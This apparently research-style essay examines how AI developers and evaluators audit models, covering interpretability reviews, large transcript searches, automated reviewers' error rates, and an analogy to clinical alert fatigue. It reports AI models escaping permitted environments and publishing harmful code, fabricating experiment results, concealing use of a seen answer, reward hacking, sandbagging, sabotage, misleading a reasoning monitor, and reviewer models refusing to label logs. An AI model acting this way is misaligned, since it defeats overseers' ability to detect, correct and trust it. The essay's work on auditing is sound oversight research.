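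The September card lists ten patterns from this review. In one, the model left out a caveat it internally treated as important. In another, it took a consequential action the user had not requested, while representing the user as having approved it. Anthropic judged that none of the ten indicated significant misalignment, but didn't report how many transcripts, findings or clusters the review covered.

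Anthropic does report such numbers elsewhere in the same card. It drew 500 random transcripts from biology and chemistry evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. An AI grader scored each transcript for sandbagging, and none got more than 1 out of 10. Similar reporting for the review of internals would add a few lines to the card.

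In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share a single underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new card adds a score for interpretability evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and an AI judge rated the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internals connect a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a concrete choice by the model. For evaluation awareness, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

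The essay argues that the card's wording leaves the true rate unclear. Its larger complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A high rate is also of limited help in choosing which transcripts people should read. The audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 investigations. If 43% of a set that large scored 6 or more, people would have about 1,760 transcripts to read, which would take nearly 300 hours at ten minutes each.

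Outside auditors may not get to choose which findings a person examines. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 could do AI research. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access to the model and its written reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on API access and some information from Anthropic. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now also need access to internals, because a model that recognises a test may not mention it in its reasoning. Without that access, an outside auditor has no internal findings to choose from and depends on the examples the developer publishes.

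### A search of 481 million transcripts

The largest search that Anthropic has described examined the text of transcripts, not activations. It followed incidents during cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and in several runs Claude broke into real systems.

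Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later said it had used an AI agent for the search because there were too many transcripts to go through quickly by other means. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

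The missing transcripts never reached the reviewers, so better judgement on their part would not have helped. This kind of error is easy to overlook because it leaves no record, unlike a reviewer's mistaken dismissal of a case, which someone can check later.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. The larger set included all transcripts from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training tasks, and the logs of subagents, which are extra copies of a model that work on parts of a task. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that this stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

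At a minute each, the 9.2 million transcripts would have taken one person about 75 years of full-time work, so people could not have done the second stage. The first stage suited its purpose because internet use usually leaves a visible mark, such as an IP address, and a broad rule can catch most such marks, whereas deception has no equivalent mark. Anthropic's summary does not say how many transcripts Claude passed on to people, or how many minor incidents were found.

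The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result only rules out recall below about 47%. That bound assumes the four cases are independent, but they all came from exercises by the same partner. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the search.

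### Do internal findings help an investigator?

The time a person spends examining features could instead go to talking to the model, setting it tasks or reading what it did. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of the two approaches in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety.

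The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations that showed it, and in others with invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method taught a model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models.

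The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if an AI judge decided that any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and configuration.

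The extra tools were either black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box, using its internals. AuditBench had five white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two forms of steering (which alters the activations while the model writes), and the logit lens (which reads an early prediction of the model's next word from a middle layer). The table shows some of the overall results.

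| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
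| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The top three tools used a second AI system to write varied prompts. Without that system, the same techniques scored 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than chat alone, partly because the agent rarely used them well. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the agent's average success rate across the five tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the gain was under one percentage point. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on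 any type of model.

SAEs made a large difference in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on the easiest version. With an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools, so an auditor with a good set of prompts would not have needed the SAE.

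More often, the agent had good evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Giving an agent more evidence can also displace more useful investigation. When the agent read summaries from Petri, it asked the model about a third as many test questions as when it had only chat, and in half of those runs it used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 instead of 60. Petri is a black-box tool, but an audit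 that gives reviewers a long list of features could have the same problem.

These results may understate how much a model's internals can help a skilled person. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a human expert might have recognised the hint about programming. The SAE and two of the other tools ran on only 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that needs a particular trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped find this, but having the model write the user's messages did, because the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic.

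On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model's internals, which may make these models easier to audit than ones whose problems developed more diffusely. They also had to filter the SAE output before the agent could use it, a step that the 35.5% result for chat alone did not require. An AI system judged whether the features active on each token shared a theme, and the tool discarded tokens where they didn't.

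Comparing versions of a model looks more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model.

### When the text is not enough

Internal evidence played a minor role in Anthropic's analysis of the cybersecurity incidents. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public repository where Python programmers download software, while its reasoning asserted that the internet was simulated. The question was whether the model had good reason to believe this.

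Behavioural experiments gave the clearest answers. Anthropic showed the incident's tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs.

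Interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state. Anthropic writes that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the written reasoning was misleading in this case. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads reasoning, the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too, and it missed the incident.

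Examining a model's internals is more useful when everyone can see what the model did but not why. In a chat with no tools for running code, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs". A reader could tell from the lack of tools that there had been no runs. The NLA also described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that it knowingly made up the result rather than being confused, and a developer might respond differently to those two problems.

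The same kind of evidence can count in a model's favour. An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search, saw the answer, used it and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic concluded that seeing the answer was an accident. Features for cheating became strongly active only afterwards. The concealment was plain from the text, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

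Internal evidence takes time to interpret, and a feature's name can be a poor guide to what it does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code in a transcript where Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials, the model searched less and often refused to continue. The feature seems to represent a warning about risky code as well as the concept itself. A reviewer who saw only its name and high activation might have concluded that it was causing the search. Because automatically written descriptions can contain made-up details, Anthropic treats a description as solid evidence only when the same concept keeps appearing, especially across several tokens.

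Evaluation awareness is the strongest case for spending reviewers' hours on a model's internals, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed such awareness, usually only in the activations, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The same check on 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff's coding sessions found signs of it in seven of about 2,700 turns. This suggests that the tool does not flag turns indiscriminately, although the coding sessions had lower stakes than many audit scenarios. A simpler probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with these results. Anthropic reported similar unspoken awareness in Mythos 5.

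Anthropic also tested whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. It suppressed the internal directions linked to being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the behavioural audit. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The ordinary audit had therefore somewhat overstated the model's safety, and reading more of its transcripts would not have shown by how much. This one experiment on a single internal concept corrected the interpretation of a whole set of behavioural tests, which is probably more useful to an audit than checking features one at a time.

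## How reliable are AI reviewers at deciding what people see?

Anthropic relies on Claude to sort, group and discard most of the material in its reviews before a person reads any of it. How well this works depends on how often an AI reviewer is wrong and on whether a second reviewer would make the same mistakes.

### One filter, then two

Write π for the base rate, s for a filter's recall and f for its false-alarm rate, the share of unimportant findings that it flags anyway. Then

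precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

For the 95% filter in the running example, π is 0.002, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05, so precision is 3.7%. Perfect recall, which means catching all 20 important findings, would raise precision only to 3.9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, raising precision to 16% if f falls to 1% and to 66% if f falls to 0.1%.

An auditor who can't build a filter that precise could add a second one and keep only the findings that both flag. Suppose the second filter has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Together they keep 0.95 × 0.95 of the important findings, which is about 18, and 0.05 × 0.05 of the others, which is about 25. The second filter loses about one more important finding but raises precision to 42%. Full checks on all 43 findings would take 86 hours, within the 100-hour budget.

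That result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the two filters' decisions, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they err on exactly the same findings. The share of unimportant findings that both flag is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

The table assumes the same correlation for the important findings.

| Correlation | Important findings kept | False alarms kept | Precision | Hours for full checks |
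|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 25 | 42% | 86 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 72 | 20% | 181 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 120 | 13% | 276 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 262 | 7% | 561 |
| 1 | 19 | 499 | 4% | 1,036 |

Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the false alarms, and any correlation above about 0.015 makes the full checks take more than 100 hours.

Correlations that small are probably hard to achieve, because filters often work from the same evidence. If an automated explanation labels a feature "deception" when it really responds to dialogue in novels, two filters that read the label are both likely to flag it, even if different companies built them. A filter that sees only the text snippets, or one that suppresses the feature and looks at what changes, is more likely to disagree.

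### Tests on transcripts that people have labelled

The 5% error rates above are assumptions. The most direct evidence on actual error rates comes from transcripts of AI agents, which people can label more easily than features. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Staff and contractors read 2,690 of them, judged 1,014 benign, and gave the other 1,676 at least one label for behaviour that could distort an evaluation, mainly reward hacking and sandbagging.

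METR asked language models to score the transcripts that people had read. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the benign transcripts, the best models caught 80 to 90% of the bad ones. Seeing the agent's written reasoning helped the models a great deal in catching sandbagging but very little in catching reward hacking. An agent usually has to cheat in code that a reviewer can read, but one that underperforms on purpose may leave no sign in its output.

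In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking as 98% and the range for sandbagging as 71 to 81%. These results are close to those from a year earlier, so newer models don't seem to have made sandbagging much easier to spot.

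Some of the cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and explained the trick in its reasoning. All the AI reviewers flagged this case.

Both catch rates are probably higher than an auditor would see in practice. METR looked for natural examples of sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model delete any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that the resulting behaviour is often obvious. The reward hacking set includes 103 unprompted examples, but METR found its cases through unusual scores, AI classifiers and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack". The 98% catch rate was therefore measured only on cases that other methods could already find.

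METR presumes that the 8,229 transcripts nobody read are benign, but expects to be wrong about 6% of them. That would be roughly 490 missed transcripts, several times the number of confirmed natural examples of reward hacking.

False alarms become the larger problem at scale. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A reviewer with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. At the running example's base rate of 0.2%, the same reviewer would raise about 51,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

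Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as reviewers, and both refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept the original one so that the results would be comparable. Refusals are a bigger risk in an audit than in an experiment, because the transcripts that trigger a model's safeguards may be the ones that most need reading. An audit should therefore count a refusal as an unreviewed case, not a clean one.

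### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common a behaviour is, but don't look feasible where someone has to catch nearly every case. The reason is that an auditor who knows a reviewer's error rates can correct a total for them without knowing which individual flags are wrong. If the reviewer flags a share q of all transcripts, then

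q = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a reviewer with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8% of transcripts, the estimated share that contains the behaviour is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 3.3%.

This works less well for rare behaviours, because a small error in f can be larger than the rate being estimated. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 6% and the auditor believes it is 5%. A behaviour present in 3.3% of transcripts would appear to be in 4.4%, which is tolerable for many purposes. A behaviour present in 0.2% would appear to be in 1.3%, more than six times the true rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 4%, the estimate for the rarer behaviour would be negative.

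Estimating f that precisely takes a lot of labelled data. Even with the 1,014 benign transcripts in MALT, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The rate may also change when the reviewer reads a new kind of transcript. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore sound for common misbehaviour, such as agents taking shortcuts on coding tasks, but it is little help to an auditor who wants to know whether 10,000 findings include 20 important ones or none.

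### Three people, six days and 1,300 transcripts

Real investigations are messier than labelled test sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the records of a security incident at OpenAI in which AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.

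The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. Reading them at eight hours a novel would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents, which often managed large trees of subagents, looked for patterns and picked out a few snippets for a person to inspect. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI, which also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The model's cybersecurity safeguards initially interfered with the analysis, and the team needed a version without them.

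METR found it hard to spot-check the results. A message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of surrounding context. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were difficult to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages takes about 33 hours, not including time to check the claims against the evidence. The investigators had to defer substantially to the agents.

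Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In a search for altered records, the AI classifiers flagged 96 transcripts but missed several others that the investigators knew about.

The analysis agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One read a transcript in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a code change with an innocuous description, but did not make clear in its account that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents in the group had approved the change. METR worries that this problem has made its own impressions of the incident too charitable.

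The second opinion is a small example of correlated errors. Both reviewers ran on the same model and read much the same material, and the second made the account worse. Asking again takes little effort, but an auditor who treats the two answers as independent confirmation will be too confident.

The checks that worked best had short, definite answers. The investigators tested whether their set of transcripts was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript in which an agent had written it. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also tested their method for reconstructing the times of individual actions against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. They had no check as simple for judging whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

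METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes. It also says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time it had without AI. Both points seem right, and they suggest using AI to find evidence and reserving human time for the claims on which the conclusions depend.

### What a person found in two hours

An experiment at Anthropic shows more clearly what human reading adds, because the researchers knew which models were saboteurs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They used two harmless versions for comparison.

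The team then ran a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic gives its models before release. Petri, the automated auditor also used in AuditBench, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by random guessing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the harmless models.

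On its own, Petri exposed only the saboteur with the most blatant training examples. Its overall report did not flag sabotage in the other two, and their average scores were no worse than the harmless models' scores.

However, Petri's summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but this information was lost when Petri combined thousands of them. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour when they would otherwise have scored 2. The average rises by only 0.07, which is easy to miss among models that all misbehave now and then. Bowman opened the transcripts with the highest scores and found clear sabotage. Scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were especially useful.

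Sorting by score worked well here but works badly for feature explanations. This may be because a single transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor is strong evidence by itself, while a high explanation score shows only that a description fits some text.

A report that listed the worst transcripts next to the averages might have recovered part of this without a person. But Bowman also had to use judgement. One of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. He looked for more examples of sabotage from that model, could not substantiate any, and kept his estimate below 50%. An automatic rule that judged each model by its worst transcript could have wrongly condemned this one.

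The experiment may exaggerate how much a person is needed, because all five models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues note that average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with a released model.

The test was also easy because the saboteurs sometimes wrote openly about their intentions and caused trouble in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. If a saboteur's every action looked like an honest mistake, a person could not identify it from any single transcript. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

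Training can improve automated auditors if it rewards the right thing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5 for investigations that looked concerning, and then for finding behaviours they had planted in the target model. Under these rewards, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. False positives stayed low only when some targets had nothing planted in them.

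The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of how well it avoided false positives. This is a good reason to include many harmless findings when training a filter for interpretability findings, because training that doesn't reward the filter for leaving them alone encourages it to flag them.

### Reviewers from the same family

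Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own work, or that of a closely related model, too favourably. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, but developers already use models this way. Claude reviews Claude throughout Anthropic's pipelines. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs from one model, then used that same model to measure how often the saboteurs misbehaved.

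The charitable accounts in the OpenAI investigation may reflect self-preference, but the evidence is ambiguous. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also did the analysis, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model. A reviewer that has just read a very long transcript might also adopt the agent's point of view, whichever company built the agent. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model would help distinguish these explanations.

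Hiding the name of the model under review may reduce favouritism, but it does not prevent errors that come from similar training. If a developer's models have all learned to accept a claim that tests passed without looking for the results, the reviewer will make the same mistake as the model it reviews. An AI reviewer could also mislabel findings deliberately, which METR could not rule out in its own investigation.

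Apollo Research recommends combining judges from different model families. For grading how severe an agent's behaviour is, it suggests a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at $0.89 per grade, or a cheaper trio at $0.34. At those prices, reviewing the 10,000 findings in the running example would cost $8,900 or $3,400. The 100 hours of expert time would cost $7,000 at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, which is less than the cost of the better panel.

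With three reviewers, an auditor could also use a majority vote, keeping the findings that at least two of them flag. If each reviewer had the 95% filter's error rates and their mistakes were independent, the vote would retain nearly all 20 important findings, along with 72 false alarms. Requiring two filters to agree would lose two of the 20, so the vote is better for an auditor who worries most about misses. Full checks on all 92 findings would take 184 hours, so a person would still have to screen them first.

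Models from three different companies may still make the same mistakes, but an auditor can measure the overlap. If two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 findings that experts have already judged unimportant, independent mistakes would produce about two or three shared flags. With 25 shared flags, the correlation would be nearly 0.5, and requiring both reviewers to flag a finding would remove only half of the first one's false alarms.

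## Why do clinicians dismiss most alerts, and what has helped?

Like the AI reviewers of agent transcripts, prescribing software produces many false alarms. It has done so for more than twenty years, and hospital records show how clinicians responded to millions of its warnings. In most studies, clinicians dismissed the large majority. They were often right to, which makes the dismissals hard to interpret.

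### A warning in the middle of a prescription

Clinical decision support software compares a patient's record with medical rules and advises clinicians as they work. For example, it shows a drug-interaction alert if a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these alerts describe the interaction and its possible consequences, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

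*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how alerts worked at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When a clinician tried to sign an order, the alert opened in a new window. The clinician could click "Erase Order" to accept the alert and cancel the order, or "Override" to dismiss the alert and place the order. One order could set off as many as 18 alerts. Warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and interactions appeared together in the same font and colour, and one click accepted or dismissed them all.

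### Many overrides are correct

Heleen van der Sijs led the introduction of prescribing software at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. Doctors there complained that the alerts were not useful and admitted they often dismissed them unread. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) reprints a 2006 review of 17 papers, which found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Warnings of serious overdoses were an exception, and clinicians at one hospital overrode 27% of them.

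Later figures are in the same range. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides to be appropriate. If that share applies to all these alerts, then out of every 100, clinicians accepted about 27, rightly dismissed 44 and wrongly dismissed 29. The average conceals very large differences between kinds of alert:

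| What the alert was about | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute from the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Substitute because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Substitute because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

An override can be correct for several reasons. The record may list an allergy that the patient doesn't have, or the patient may have taken the same combination before without trouble. The doctor may also know about the risk and plan to monitor it, or have no better drug to offer. Van der Sijs points out that a doctor who cancels a good prescription after a false alert has made a medication error. A log of overrides doesn't show whether the doctor weighed the risk or never read the warning.

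Wrongly overriding an alert can still harm patients. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. In cases where the patient then received the drug, reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' ratings looked for injuries. They found a definite or possible injury after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. However, 52 of the 56 injuries were only possible effects of the drug, because very sick patients can deteriorate for many other reasons.

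Other studies disagree about how often clinicians are right to override alerts, partly because they cover different alerts and use different standards. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys and found that only 29.4% of 289 overrides met the criteria for an appropriate override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at another teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. A high override rate is therefore a reason to look at an alert more closely, but it is weak evidence by itself that clinicians have stopped paying attention.

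### Overload or distrust?

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings when there are many and most are unhelpful. One explanation is overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort and so miss useful ones. If this is right, attention should recover when the number of alerts falls.

The other explanation is learned distrust. A clinician learns that a certain alert is usually wrong and stops reading it, even on a quiet day. This resembles probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it has proved worthwhile. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are useful, and a clinician responds to 10 of the 100 without reading any. On average, only one of those 10 would be useful, and the clinician would miss the other nine useful alerts. If distrust is the cause, reducing the number of alerts would not help much unless the remaining ones were also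 more accurate.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested several versions of these ideas using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as for a vaccine or diabetes test that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug warnings, so the reminders are more informative for testing these ideas.

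Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug warnings were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

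The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and it may not reflect fatigue. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, even if they read every one. That is within the estimate's margin of error, a fall of 18% to 40%. In that case, the extra reminder would neither distract clinicians nor lead them to act on more reminders.

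Data on repeated reminders have a similar problem. When a clinician dismissed a reminder the first time, the chance of dismissing a later repeat was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% when the clinician had accepted the first one. The clinician might distrust the reminders, or a patient who refused a vaccine in March might have refused it again in June. Ancker and colleagues did not have the expert reviews of individual alerts needed to distinguish these explanations.

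Ancker and colleagues also tested desensitisation, the idea that people respond less to any alert as they get used to it, however accurate it is. Of six new reminders that they could follow for at least six months, only one, for flu vaccination, had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. That drop may have occurred because many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find a decline, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

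Clinicians report both overload and habit. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, some recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest, and some found reading and interpreting alerts exhausting. One doctor became more careful after a mistake but said the old habit returned when nothing else went wrong for a while. Some said an alert they dismissed quickly could still be useful because it had made them think. Newton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask clinicians about fatigue as well as count overrides.

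A better test of the two explanations is to remove many poor alerts and see whether clinicians pay more attention to the rest.

### Turning off the less serious warnings

In January 2014, Bayview turned off interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after. Clinicians cancelled 5.3% of the orders with alerts before the change and 7.4% after.

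To see which alerts clinicians were responding to, the researchers looked separately at orders with only one alert:

| Kind of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

If overload caused the dismissals, acceptance of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts should have risen once clinicians had fewer other alerts to deal with, but neither rose. Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this may only reflect which alerts were left. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would explain the whole increase. The researchers could not check this, because the earlier records did not separate the two levels.

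The change may still have been worthwhile. The published rates imply about 22,000 fewer overrides and about 370 fewer cancelled orders in five months, or roughly 60 fewer interruptions for each lost cancellation. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of those cancellations would have protected a patient, which the study did not measure. A deeper cut might have had more effect, because clinicians still saw many poor alerts. After the change, duplicate-drug warnings made up 77% of the single alerts and appeared even for drugs that doctors normally reorder several times a day.

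### Severity levels and hard stops

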